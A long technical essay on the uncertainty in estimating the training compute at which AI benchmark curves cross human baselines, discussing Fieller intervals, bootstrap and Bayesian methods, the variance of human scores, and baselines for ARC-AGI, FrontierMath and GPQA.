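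Suppose the true slope is 3 points, its standard error is 6.5 and the other inputs are as before, so the true crossing is 6.7 orders of magnitude above mean compute. Only about 7 percent of studies would get a finite interval, and only 56 percent of those intervals would contain the true crossing. Coverage is this low because an interval is finite only when the estimated slope is significant, which here requires a slope of at least 12.7 points in either direction. That is more than four times the true value, and an overestimated slope gives a crossing that is far too low.

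### Using outside knowledge about the slope

The theorem depends on allowing true slopes arbitrarily close to zero. Engineers who calibrate instruments often reply that such slopes are impossible in their work. Parker, Vining and colleagues make this argument in *The Prediction Properties of Inverse and Reverse Regression*, a study motivated by the calibration of flight instruments at NASA. They say that for a reasonably precise instrument, a slope of zero is about a hundred standard deviations from the expected value, so in practice it never occurs. But they expect the usual approach to have severe problems when the precision is as poor as 50 percent of the instrument's range.

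Benchmark fits estimate the slope of accuracy against compute rather imprecisely, so the fit alone can't rule out a slope near zero. Outside evidence can help. The slopes on similar benchmarks may never fall below some value, and few people would expect accuracy to stay flat over several orders of magnitude of compute in the middle of a benchmark's range.

Suppose that, in the example with a slope standard error of 6.5, the analyst is sure the true slope is at least 4 points per order of magnitude of compute. The gap between the human score and mean accuracy has an upper limit of 27.6 points (20 plus 1.96 times its standard error of 3.86). Dividing 27.6 by 4 puts the crossing at most 6.9 orders of magnitude above mean compute. Together with Fieller's lower limit, this gives an interval from 0.70 to 6.9, which has at least 95 percent coverage if the assumption about the slope is right. A minimum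 slope of 8 would lower the upper limit to 3.4. Because the upper limit comes mostly from the assumption, a report of the interval should state the minimum slope and the evidence for it.

### Profile likelihood, the bootstrap and Bayesian fitting

Testing each candidate also works for an S-shaped curve, although there is no quadratic to solve. In the profile likelihood method, an analyst forces the curve through the true human score at a candidate x and refits everything else, including that score. The fitted human score can differ from the measured one, but the difference lowers the likelihood, which is how probable the data are under the refitted curve. The candidate stays in the 95 percent set if the natural logarithm of the likelihood is within 1.92 of its best value without the constraint. For ratios of coefficients in a linear regression, Dufour shows that inverting the likelihood-ratio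 test gives a general version of Fieller's set. With an S-shaped curve, the set can extend much further above the best estimate than below it, and it can be unbounded if moving the candidate ever higher hardly worsens the fit.

The cutoff of 1.92 is a large-sample approximation. It becomes unreliable with only about ten models, or when the estimated ceiling reaches its limit of 100 percent. The method also assumes the analyst has chosen the right curve shape and distribution for the models' scatter.

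The bootstrap needs fewer assumptions about the scatter. An analyst draws models with replacement from the original list and refits the curve, then draws people with replacement from the human study and recalculates their average score. The analyst then finds the compute at which the new curve crosses the new average. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the crossings form the interval. Both draws are necessary, as the nasturtium example showed. If the analyst also resamples questions, models and people should be scored on the same resampled set, because a harder set lowers both scores.

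This procedure assumes that the models are independent. Models from one developer often share data and methods, so resampling whole families of models is safer than resampling single models. Franz found that with fewer than 15 observations, bootstrap intervals contained the true value slightly less often than intended, and a benchmark fit may well include fewer than 15 families.

Flat or falling curves are a more serious problem. In the illustration with a slope standard error of 6.5, about 3 percent of normally distributed draws have a slope of zero or less. If the analyst treats these draws as never reaching the human score, more than 2.5 percent of the results are infinite and the interval has no upper limit, in agreement with Fieller. If the analyst drops them, the upper limit is almost 12 orders of magnitude above mean compute, and the interval's coverage is not guaranteed.

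von Luxburg and Franz discuss two versions of the bootstrap that can return unbounded sets. One, proposed by J. T. Hwang in 1995, resamples the test statistic in Fieller's method (the difference h − a − b × x divided by its standard error) and then solves the same quadratic with the resampled cutoff. The other is their own and uses separate intervals for the numerator and the denominator. If each has 97.5 percent coverage, dividing the ends of one by the ends of the other gives a set with at least 95 percent coverage. It is wider than necessary but makes few assumptions, and in their simulations it did well with strongly skewed data that have many extreme values.

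A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible different values of the slope, the ceiling and the human score are before the data are seen. Combining it with the data gives a posterior distribution for the crossing. This is a natural way to use outside knowledge, but when the data are weak, the answer depends largely on the prior. In the illustration with a slope standard error of 6.5, a normal prior for the slope with mean 10 and standard deviation 3 gives a 95 percent interval from 1.03 to 4.24. With a prior mean of 6, the interval runs from about 1.4 to more than 10. Bayesian intervals are finite too, so the Gleser–Hwang theorem applies to them unless the prior correctly rules out slopes near zero.

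| Method | Slope standard error 3 | Slope standard error 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Delta method | 0.64 to 2.70 | −0.21 to 3.55 |
| Fieller, or profile likelihood for a line | 0.90 to 3.49 | 0.70 to no upper limit |
| Simulation, counting flat and falling lines as no crossing | 0.90 to 3.49 | 0.70 to no upper limit |
| Dividing separate 97.5 percent intervals | 0.61 to 5.43 | 0.43 to no upper limit |
| Bayesian, slope prior 10 ± 3 | 1.03 to 3.21 | 1.03 to 4.24 |

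*Illustration with invented inputs: 95 percent intervals for the crossing, in orders of magnitude above mean compute. The unbounded sets also have a part far below mean compute, which the table omits.*

Simulation and Fieller's method agree when the slope is well measured, so the choice between them is mostly a matter of convenience. If the slope is poorly measured, only the delta method and the Bayesian fit give an upper limit, and only the Bayesian fit makes clear where that limit comes from.

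### Regressing compute on accuracy instead

Fitting a line that predicts log compute from accuracy, then reading off its value at the human score, seems to avoid dividing by an uncertain slope. Parker and colleagues call this reverse regression. Many older papers call it the inverse method and the usual approach the classical method.

In 1967 R. G. Krutchkoff compared classical and reverse regression in simulations and recommended reverse regression because its mean squared error, the average squared distance between estimate and truth, was smaller. Parker and colleagues recount the objections that soon followed. E. J. Williams pointed out in 1969 that the reciprocal of a normally distributed slope has infinite variance, so the classical estimate has an infinite mean squared error, while the reverse estimate has a finite one. He concluded that mean squared error was unsuitable for comparing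 the two. Joseph Berkson and Max Halperin showed that in large samples reverse regression has the smaller error only for inputs close to the average. *On the Choice of Regression in Linear Calibration* (1970) presents a theoretical analysis in which Krutchkoff's conclusion holds only for small samples. The advantage of reverse regression also shrinks when the new response is an average of several observations, as a human baseline is.

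Reverse regression has a smaller variance because it pulls estimates toward mean compute. For a straight line, the reverse estimate's distance from the mean is the classical estimate's distance multiplied by R², the share of the variance in accuracy that the line explains. If the slope in the illustration, which is four standard errors from zero, came from a fit to 12 models, R² is 0.62. The crossing then falls from 1.67 to 1.03 orders of magnitude above mean compute, which lowers the compute estimate by a factor of 4.4. Reverse regression puts the crossing too low when the human score is above the average score of the models in the fit, as expert scores often are.

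In their own simulations, Parker and colleagues found that the classical and reverse approaches gave practically the same results for precise instruments. For a very noisy instrument, with two readings at each of three input values, both kinds of interval contained the true value in about 95 percent of runs, but the classical intervals were more than twice as wide on average at the ends of the range. The inputs ran from −1 to 1, and at those ends the classical estimates were about 0.13 units too far from the average input, while the reverse estimates were about 0.17 units too close to it.

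Statisticians still disagree about whether the debate over reverse regression is settled. Fox wrote in 1991 that the early controversy "has largely been resolved", while Jensen and Ramirez (2013) called the debate long-standing and unresolved. Much of the answer depends on where the unknown input comes from. Reverse regression makes sense when the new case comes from the same population as the fitted ones, such as a model with undisclosed compute that resembles the models in the fit. It then estimates the average log compute of models with that score.

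A human baseline differs because people are not drawn from the population of models. The reverse estimate also depends on which models are in the data. Adding many small models would lower the average compute at a given score even if the relationship between compute and accuracy stayed the same. The classical regression is therefore the better choice for human crossings, with a Fieller or likelihood interval to express its uncertainty.

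### The trend's crossing and a new model's crossing

All the intervals so far describe the compute at which the average trend reaches the human score. A developer planning a training run may have a different question, namely how much compute one new model would need. That model will probably lie above or below the trend. If it deviates by e points, it reaches the human score where

h = a + b × x + e

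The best estimate of x is unchanged, but the variance gains a term for the scatter of models about the line:

Var(x_new) ≈ [Var(h) + Var(a) + x*² × Var(b) + Var(e)] / b²

This is the earlier distinction between regulation and calibration, which Greenwell and Schubert Kabban illustrate with an experiment on crystals. From the weights of 14 crystals grown for different lengths of time, they estimate that crystals take 15.9 hours to reach an average weight of 8 grams, with a 95 percent interval from 14.7 to 17.2 hours. The interval for the growing time of a single 8-gram crystal has to be wider, because that crystal may be heavy or light for its age.

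In the illustration with a slope standard error of 3, suppose models scatter about the line with a standard deviation of 7 points. The Fieller interval for the trend then runs from 0.90 to 3.49 orders of magnitude above mean compute. The interval for a single new model is wider, from 0.35 to 4.04 orders of magnitude, or about 2 to 11,000 times mean compute.

With enough models and enough human test-takers, the interval for the trend's crossing can be made as narrow as one likes, provided the line is the right shape, but the interval for a new model's crossing will always reflect a standard error of at least 7/12, or 0.58 orders of magnitude, a factor of 3.8 in compute. Neither interval describes the first model to reach the human score. When many developers train models at similar levels of compute, the first to reach that score is likely to be unusually good for its compute, and so to need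 less compute than the trend suggests.

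## How uncertain measured human scores are

The calculations so far took the standard error of the human score as given. An analyst has to estimate it from the study that tested the people, and it covers only sampling error, which comes from testing a limited number of people on a limited number of questions and shrinks as the study grows. The score also depends on the definition of the baseline (who counts, whether to take the average or the best result, and whether people work alone or in teams) and on test conditions such as time, pay and tools. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't reduce the differences these choices cause.

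Suppose the target is the average score experts would get with a full day to work, but the researchers allowed only one hour, which lowers the average by 5 points. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the typical error in the measured average is √(15²/n + 5²) for n people, or 6.9 points with 10 people, 5.2 with 100 and 5.0 with 1,000. With 1,000 people, the confidence interval is less than 2 points wide but is centered about 5 points below the target.

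An analyst who doesn't know how much the time limit affected human scores can state a range of plausible scores and convert both ends into training compute. Choosing between the average expert and the best expert is a matter of definition rather than error, because each has a true score that AI would reach at a different amount of compute. It is better to report both amounts than to average the two scores, since the result would apply to neither expert.

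### Error bars from counting answers

If N independent answers each have probability p of being right, the standard error of the share of right answers is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)

This is the binomial standard error. At a score of 60 percent, it is 4.9 points for 100 answers and 1.5 points for 1,000. The usual 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent observations is approximately normal.

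The approximation is poor with few observations. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t use the CLT in LLM evals*, simulated 80,000 sets of benchmark results, each with between 3 and 100 questions, and counted how often various intervals contained the true accuracy. In small samples, the usual interval and the bootstrap contained it much less often than they should have. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that starts from a uniform prior, in which every accuracy from 0 to 100 percent is equally plausible. The Wilson interval resembles Fieller's method. It keeps every value of p that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, using the standard error at that p. The Clopper–Pearson interval is also available, and is safe but wider than necessary.

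Their simulations concern AI models, but the same arithmetic applies to people. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes abstract-reasoning benchmarks, has suitable data. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only two of the twelve who tried another did.

| Result | Usual interval | Wilson | Bayesian |
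|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 100 to 100 | 72 to 100 | 72 to 100 |
| 2 of 12 | −4 to 38 | 5 to 45 | 5 to 45 |

*95 percent intervals, in percent, for the share of people who would finish each game, calculated from ARC Prize's counts.*

The usual interval has zero width in the first row and includes impossible values in the second. The other two intervals agree closely, and both are wide because ten or twelve people give only a rough estimate of human performance on a single task.

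### Why 10 people answering 100 questions are not 1,000 answers

The binomial formula requires independent answers. Answers from the same person aren't independent, because someone who is strong on one question tends to be strong on the next. Answers to the same question are related as well, since a hard question is hard for most people. To allow for this, one can write each answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong) as a sum:

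answer = overall mean + person effect + question effect + remainder

The person effect is how far someone's long-run score is above or below the average, and the question effect is how much easier or harder the question is than a typical one. The remainder is everything else, including luck and isolated facts that one person happens to know.

Now let P people all answer the same Q questions, and average the P × Q answers. Each person's effect is present in all Q of that person's answers, so adding questions doesn't average it away. Only adding people does. In the same way, only adding questions reduces the question effects. The remainder alone benefits from the full number of answers. The variance of the average score is therefore

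Var(h) = σ_person² / P + σ_question² / Q + σ_rest² / (P × Q)

where each σ is the standard deviation of that component. For right-or-wrong answers the three variances add up to p(1 − p), the variance of a single answer from a random person to a random question.

Take an invented example with an average score of 60 percent, a standard deviation of 15 points among people and 25 points among questions. A single answer has variance 0.24, of which people account for 0.0225 and questions for 0.0625, leaving 0.155 for the remainder. With 10 people and 100 questions, the variance of the average is

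0.00225 + 0.000625 + 0.000155 = 0.00303

which gives a standard error of 5.5 points. The binomial formula with N = 1,000 gives 1.5. The thousand answers are worth about as much as 79 independent ones.

| Design | If the questions are a sample | For these questions only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people, 100 questions | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| 10 people, 200 questions | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| 20 people, 100 questions | 4.3 | 3.5 |
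| 100 people, 10 questions | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| Binomial formula, 1,000 answers | 1.5 | 1.5 |

*Illustration with invented inputs: standard error of the average human score, in points. The last column leaves out the question term.*

Doubling the number of questions barely reduces the standard error in this example, because most of the uncertainty comes from testing only ten people. Even with unlimited questions, the standard error would not fall below 4.7 points.

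An analyst who has each person's score can get the last column without estimating the components, by dividing the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of people. The result includes both the person term and the remainder. With the Student's t multiplier for 10 people, 2.26, the 95 percent interval in the first row extends 11 points each way, compared with 3 points from the binomial formula.

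Bowyer and colleagues also simulated data with between 2 and 60 clusters, or groups of related answers, of five questions each. Intervals that ignored the clusters were much too narrow. The standard correction, clustered standard errors, was also inadequate when there was little data. A Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own accuracy worked better. In their example, a cluster is a set of questions about one reading passage, but one person's answers to several questions also form a cluster, and many human baselines rest on ten people or fewer.

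### When people and models answer the same questions

Whether to include the question term depends on what the crossing is meant to describe. If it describes one published benchmark, and both people and models answered every question, the questions are fixed and the term is zero. An unusually hard set of questions would lower both the human score and the benchmark curve, but both would still describe the same test.

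Researchers often save money by giving people only part of a benchmark, then compare the human score with models' scores on the whole benchmark. This brings back the question term, because the part may be easier or harder than the rest. Scoring the models on the same part removes the term but makes the curve noisier.

If the benchmark stands for a wider field, such as graduate-level biology, its questions are a sample even when people and models answered all of them. The error then cancels only in part. The relevant quantity is the difference between the human score and a model's score, and its variance due to the choice of questions is

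(σ_H² + σ_M² − 2 × ρ × σ_H × σ_M) / Q

where σ_H and σ_M are the standard deviations of question difficulty for people and for models, and ρ is the correlation between the two. With 100 questions and both standard deviations at 25 points, the standard error is 3.5 points if the correlation is zero, 2.5 points if it is 0.5, and nothing if the same questions are equally hard for both. In practice one subtracts the two scores question by question and treats the differences as a single sample, which is the paired comparison that Bowyer and colleagues describe. The correlation may well be low on a benchmark whose designers looked for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI.

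The person term doesn't cancel in any of these cases, because the models' scores don't depend on which people took the test.

### The spread among people

As in the earlier example of 100 experts, the standard error applies to the crossing for the average person, and the spread of ability applies to the range of crossings from weak to strong people. The spread also determines how likely a given model is to outscore a randomly chosen expert. Raw scores exaggerate the spread when each person answers few questions, because the observed variance is the true variance among people plus the variance from noise in each person's score. In the illustration above, if people's true scores had a standard deviation of 15 points and each person answered five random questions, their observed scores would have a standard deviation of about 26 points. Lines drawn at the 10th and 90th percentiles of the observed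 scores would be too far apart, and so would their crossings.

Real differences among people can still be large. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,729 people online to take the original ARC benchmark (now called ARC-AGI-1), in which test-takers infer a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and apply it to a new grid. Most participants received five random tasks. On the harder of the two task sets, where the average score was 64 percent, 34 percent of people solved every task they tried and 17 percent solved none. If everyone had been equally able, about 11 percent would have solved all five tasks and fewer than 1 percent would have solved none. Part of the gap arises because some people quit early, and solving all or none is more likely with fewer tasks, but much of it must reflect differences in ability or effort.

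Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose accounting for the spread in human scores by reporting the percentage of people an AI system outperforms. They would test the system under the same conditions as a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. They consider requiring the system to beat the best person in the sample, but point out that the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to quantify. The maximum also tends to rise with the number of people tested. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 points, the best of 10 people will on average score 23 points above the mean, and the best of 100 people 38 points above it. The median avoids this problem, and for normally distributed scores its standard error is only about 25 percent larger than that of the mean.

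### From one annotator to a thousand test-takers

Early human baselines often came from very few people. ImageNet, a benchmark in which systems sort photographs into 1,000 categories, had a much-quoted human error rate of 5.1 percent. That figure came from one annotator, Andrej Karpathy, who labeled 1,500 images after practicing on others. A second annotator with less practice got 12 percent wrong on a smaller set. The binomial standard error of Karpathy's figure is 0.6 points, which covers only how much his own score would vary on other images. Differences among people are probably the largest source of uncertainty, but they can't be estimated from one person's score.

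ARC-AGI-1 started in much the same way. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people tried the private test tasks, scored 97 and 98 percent, and between them solved every task. LeGris and colleagues found a far lower average, but they used tasks from the benchmark's public sets, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

Their study also shows that sampling error can be small when many people take part. On the harder set, 946 people took part and about ten attempted each of the 400 tasks. They averaged 64 percent within three attempts. Scores between 0 and 100 percent with that average can't have a standard deviation above 48 points, so the standard error from sampling people is at most about 1.6 points. The number of attempts allowed matters much more, since people averaged only 48 percent on their first attempt and 60 percent within two. For 98.8 percent of the tasks, at least one person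 found the solution.

Dropouts added uncertainty that more participants wouldn't have reduced. A quarter of the people on the harder set quit before the end, which left 13 percent of the expected data missing. LeGris and colleagues therefore give a range, from 56 percent if every missing task counts as a failure to 69 percent if every one counts as a success. They consider both extremes unrealistic, but the true figure for the people they recruited should lie between them, apart from sampling error.

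### The dispute over the ARC-AGI-2 baseline

For the next version of the benchmark, ARC Prize ran its own tests. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports on 407 people who worked alone at computers in a conference room, in 90-minute sessions. They received $115 to $150, plus $5 for each puzzle solved. Together they made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 candidate puzzles, and 62 percent of the attempts succeeded. The binomial standard error would be 0.4 points if the attempts were independent. Because each person made about 33 attempts, it could be as high as about 2.4 points.

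The disagreement over what counts as the human baseline is far larger than that. ARC Prize's public page for the benchmark, *ARC-AGI-2*, says that tasks were kept in its three evaluation sets only if at least two people had solved them, or part of them, within two attempts. ARC Prize's leaderboard lists a "human panel" at 100 percent, but when the benchmark launched, eWeek reported a human average of 60 percent. A later forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, argues that the leaderboard is misleading because readers will compare the 100 percent with the 98 percent listed for ARC-AGI-1, which one person scored. It estimates from a chart that an average of about 4.8 people solved each task in the set used to rank AI systems. Nine or ten people had tried each task, so average human performance on that set comes to 53 percent or lower.

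| What the number describes | Score (percent) |
|---|---|
| Average on the set used to rank AI systems, estimated from a chart | 53 or lower |
| Average reported at launch | 60 |
| All attempts, including puzzles later dropped | 62 |
| Attempts pooled, as reported after task selection | 66 |
| Attempts averaged by task, as reported after task selection | 75 |
| Tasks solved at least in part by two or more people | 100 |

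*Candidate human baselines for ARC-AGI-2.*

Most of the differences have simple explanations. According to the forum post, the 75 percent probably reflects the public training tasks, which are easier and more numerous than the evaluation tasks. The other figure is 100 percent because ARC Prize dropped the tasks that failed the rule. A task can pass the rule even if most people can't solve it. If only one person in nine can solve a task, there is a 26 percent chance that at least two of nine testers will succeed, and a 61 percent chance that at least two of 18 will. Testing more people therefore raises a score based on whether anyone succeeded, instead of making it more precise.

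The 100 percent supports Chollet and colleagues' claim that the tasks are within human reach, but it isn't the score of any one person or even of a typical pair of people. For estimating the training compute at which AI matches ordinary test-takers, the average on the evaluation set is the better choice, and the only estimate of that average is a rough 53 percent. Whether AI has reached the human level depends on which of the two scores is used. When the forum post first appeared, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 52.9 percent, which is level with the average person by this estimate but barely halfway to the panel's 100 percent. A later update to the post mentions a score of 85 percent for Google's Gemini Deep Think, which is above every average in the table but still below the panel's score.

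The test conditions may have lowered the averages. As noted in the forum post, someone who has 90 minutes and is paid $5 per solved task earns more by skipping hard tasks than by persisting. The median time per attempt was 2.3 minutes. Nobody has measured how much better people would do with a fixed set of tasks and no time limit, so an analyst can at best state a range for this effect.

ARC Prize changed its definition of the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 after releasing the benchmark. An AI system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize originally used the second-best person on each level of a game, but found that this made luck too important and switched to the median person. Together with a change to the scoring cap, this raised scores by about half a point. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that only people who completed the level are ranked, so the median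 leaves out those who failed. In the public games, which are easier than the private ones, people finished the whole game in 145 of 342 plays, or 42 percent. A system that matches this baseline is therefore as efficient as the typical person who succeeds, which is a higher standard than the typical person who tries.

### Teams and pooled scores on FrontierMath

Epoch AI faced similar choices with FrontierMath, a benchmark of 300 very hard mathematics problems. It invited about forty subject experts and exceptional undergraduates to a competition at MIT and divided them into eight teams. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems, with internet access but no AI tools. Epoch AI offered prizes of up to $1,000 to motivate them.

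The teams generally solved between 13 and 26 percent of the problems, and averaged 19 percent. The AI model o4-mini-medium solved five problems, or 22 percent, which is less than one problem more than the average team. Together, the teams solved eight different problems, for a pooled score of 35 percent. Epoch AI considers the average somewhat too low, because no team had an expert in all four of the advanced subjects. It considers the pooled score too high, because the eight teams together had eight tries at each problem and the model had one.

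If all eight teams scored between 13 and 26 percent, the standard error from sampling teams is at most 2.5 percentage points. The choice of problems adds more uncertainty. Fifteen of the 23 problems went unsolved, so difficulty varied a great deal, and treating the problems as a random sample of the benchmark would give a standard error of more than 5 points. They weren't a random sample, though, because Epoch AI chose them partly to suit the participants' expertise. Seventy percent were of research-level difficulty, compared with 40 percent in the full benchmark.

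To correct for this, Epoch AI weighted the results by the full benchmark's mix of difficulty levels. The average rose from 19 to about 30 percent and the pooled score from 35 to 52 percent. But the same weighting put o4-mini-medium at about 37 percent, and it had scored only 19 percent when Epoch AI ran it on the full benchmark. One likely reason is that the easier problems in the competition were easier than others in the same category. The adjusted scores also depend heavily on the three graduate-level problems among the competition's 23. That category makes up 40 percent of the full benchmark, so each of the three counts for about 13 percentage points.

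Epoch AI considered 30 to 50 percent the most informative baseline but called it ambiguous. If scores are assumed to rise 12 points with each tenfold increase in compute, that 20-point range corresponds to a 46-fold range in compute. The comparison on the 23 shared problems is more reliable because it needs no adjustment for difficulty. Under those rules, the model and the average team were about equal on these problems.

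The time limit gave a team that attempted every problem an average of 12 minutes for each, while participants who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on their favorite problem. Epoch AI thinks people might do substantially better with more time. If so, the range of scores for mathematicians given more time is higher, and a larger competition with the same time limit wouldn't show how much higher.

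### What evaluation reports disclose

Analysts who estimate crossings usually take the human score from someone else's report, so they depend on what it contains. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for how the reports that AI companies publish with new models should cover tests of chemical and biological knowledge. For human baselines, a report should at least give the number of participants, their qualifications and scores, the time they had and the resources they could use. Full credit also requires an uncertainty measure, a description of recruitment and incentives, the time people actually spent, and any differences between the human and AI tests. These items cover most of what an analyst needs to separate sampling error from the effects of definitions and test conditions, although the standard doesn't require individual scores or results for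 each question. The later *Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds a question about which sources of uncertainty an evaluation leaves out.

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate their standard with a hypothetical report in which 15 experts average 62 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 51.7 to 72.3. If AI scores rise 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training compute, even this example of good practice would leave the compute at which AI matches the experts uncertain by a factor of seven in each direction.

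Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three company reports from spring 2025 with the standard, which was not yet published when the companies wrote them. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria in part or in full, but any single evaluation usually met far fewer. On a test of practical virology, the OpenAI and Anthropic reports gave human scores but no labeled confidence intervals for the models. The Google DeepMind report gave the intervals but no human scores, and it did not compare Gemini with human experts on any of its chemical and biological tests.

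Reed and colleagues filled the gap with expert scores from the benchmarks' own publications. Gemini was above the experts on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. On the virology test, though, the experts took a harder version that required them to pick every correct option, while the model had to choose only one. The format made a large difference for OpenAI's o3, which scored 59 percent on the easier version and 44 percent when the test's developers later ran it on the harder one. Comparing the experts' score on the harder version with a curve fitted to models' scores on the easier one would underestimate the crossing compute, however many experts had taken the test.

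## How steep real benchmark curves are

The effect of an error in the human score on the compute estimate depends on the slope of the benchmark curve. Real slopes can be estimated from training series and from regressions across released models. In a training series, one developer trains models of several sizes by the same method, so nearly all the difference in their scores comes from scale. The slope shows how much extra compute raises scores under that method, but a series usually has only a handful of models and provides no evidence about other developers' methods.

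A regression across released models uses more data and describes the models that people use. But developers who spend more on compute also tend to differ in their data, methods and release dates. If compute is the only predictor in the regression, its slope also includes the effects of those differences.

### Extrapolating from GPT-3

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave benchmark scores for eight models of different sizes. Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, used these scores to estimate how much compute a model would need to score near-perfectly. All eight models had trained on the same 300 billion tokens, more than the small ones could use efficiently. This made the small models unusually good for their size, so a plot of accuracy against size would have understated the gain from scaling up. Finnveden therefore related accuracy to loss, which measures how badly a model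 predicts the next token, and then converted loss into compute with a scaling law, an empirical formula that links loss to model size and amount of data.

To compare 11 categories of task, Finnveden rescaled accuracy so that guessing was 0 and the best possible score was 100. Where a human score was available, Finnveden set the best possible score about 5 percent above it. An error in the human score would therefore have changed the curve as well as the target.

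Scores in most categories rose in a roughly straight line, and Finnveden fitted both lines and sigmoids. Finnveden thought the lines would probably reach scores above 90 percent too early, while the sigmoids were more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic. Finnveden concluded that near-optimal performance would take at least about three orders of magnitude more compute, and that five or six would more likely than not be enough. The conversion from loss to compute was also uncertain, since a second set of constants from the same scaling-law paper gave compute figures two to five times as high.

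In 2023, Finnveden redrew the graphs with a newer scaling law and PaLM, a larger model from Google. By this reading, an average score of 90 percent was about one order of magnitude of compute away, and 95 percent about three. Going from 90 to 95 percent would take two orders of magnitude, a slope of only 2.5 points per order. A sigmoid from 0 to 100 that passes through both scores has a slope of about 9 points per order at its midpoint. On such a curve, a 5-point error in the human score would change the estimated compute needed to reach it by a factor of about 3.5 near the middle and 100 between 90 and 95 percent.

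Finnveden's extrapolations are now mainly of historical interest, but GPT-4 provided a partial test of them. OpenAI had published GPT-4's scores on only four of the benchmarks. On average, these scores matched the trend, although GPT-4 was above it on one benchmark and below it on two. An average over several benchmarks may therefore be easier to extrapolate than a score on a single benchmark, but a human baseline usually applies to only one benchmark.

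### Why multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict

Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but accuracy on multiple-choice tests often doesn't rise smoothly. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the difference to the incorrect answer options. The study covers five model families and twelve benchmarks, and uses a common scoring method that counts the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer.

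Suppose a model gives the correct option on a four-option question a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if it splits the remaining 0.6 equally among the wrong options, since each gets 0.2, but incorrectly if it puts all 0.6 on one of them. Accuracy therefore depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong options, which is harder to predict from compute than the probability of the correct one.

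Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely the score on each question followed compute within each model family. In their example, ARC Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles, about 90 percent of the questions had a correlation with compute above 0.75 when the score was the log probability of the correct answer. Only 40 percent did when they rescaled the probabilities to add up to one over the available options. Scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the correlations further. They argue that averaging over questions doesn't solve the problem, because shifts in probability among wrong options don't cancel out.

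A slope measured on small models may therefore not hold for larger ones, even if the probability they assign to correct answers rises steadily with size. The finding applies less directly to many current tests. The largest models in the study had only 13 billion parameters, and on GPQA Diamond, for example, Epoch AI asks models to reason in writing before choosing an answer, instead of comparing the probabilities they assign to the options.

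### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* provides some of the best evidence that sigmoid fits can extrapolate well. In its longest experiment, the researchers trained one model for 100,000 hours of chip time. They fitted a sigmoid to the first 50,000 hours, excluding the very early part of training, and the extended curve closely matched the scores from the second half. The score was the share of correct solutions to 1,000 mathematics problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. This was a favorable case because the method and test stayed the same and the extrapolation covered only a doubling of compute, or 0.3 orders of magnitude.

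The fitted ceiling depended on details of the training method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52 to 61 percent. If the human score on these problems were 57 percent, the fitted curve would reach it only with the more precise arithmetic. Some other changes left the ceiling almost unchanged but let the model approach it with less compute. Some methods that did better at low compute did worse at high compute, so comparing methods on short runs can be misleading.

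These slopes aren't interchangeable with slopes in total training compute. The study reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, used only 3.75 percent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for the earlier main stage of training. Adding that share moves a model 0.016 orders of magnitude to the right on a plot of total compute, so any improvement from reinforcement learning looks like a nearly vertical jump. In a regression that mixes models with and without this stage, the jump ends up as scatter or is attributed to something else.

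### Slopes across released models

Denain (2025) gives the most direct figures for released models in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, an analysis for Epoch AI. Above 10^24 FLOP, accuracy on GPQA Diamond rises by around 12 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. Below that level, most models do little better than guessing. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition-style math problems, the slope is around 17 points per tenfold increase, but the trend is much noisier. Denain gives no standard error for either slope and notes that the trends exclude many of the best models, such as OpenAI's o1, because their training compute is unknown.

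A data table that Epoch AI published with the analysis shows how sensitive such slopes can be. The table is older than the text and lacks the newest models mentioned there. It has 48 entries for GPQA Diamond, 20 of them with a compute estimate. The slopes below come from ordinary least-squares lines through those 20 entries and are not Epoch AI's own results.

| Models in the fit | Number | Slope | Standard error | Effect of a 5-point error on crossing compute |
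|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with a compute estimate | 20 | 10.8 | 3.2 | factor of 2.9 |
| Only those with at least 10^24 FLOP | 14 | 3.9 | 3.3 | factor of 19 |
| The same, without two DeepSeek models | 12 | 9.1 | 3.4 | factor of 3.5 |

*Slopes on GPQA Diamond, in accuracy points per order of magnitude, calculated from Epoch AI's older table.*

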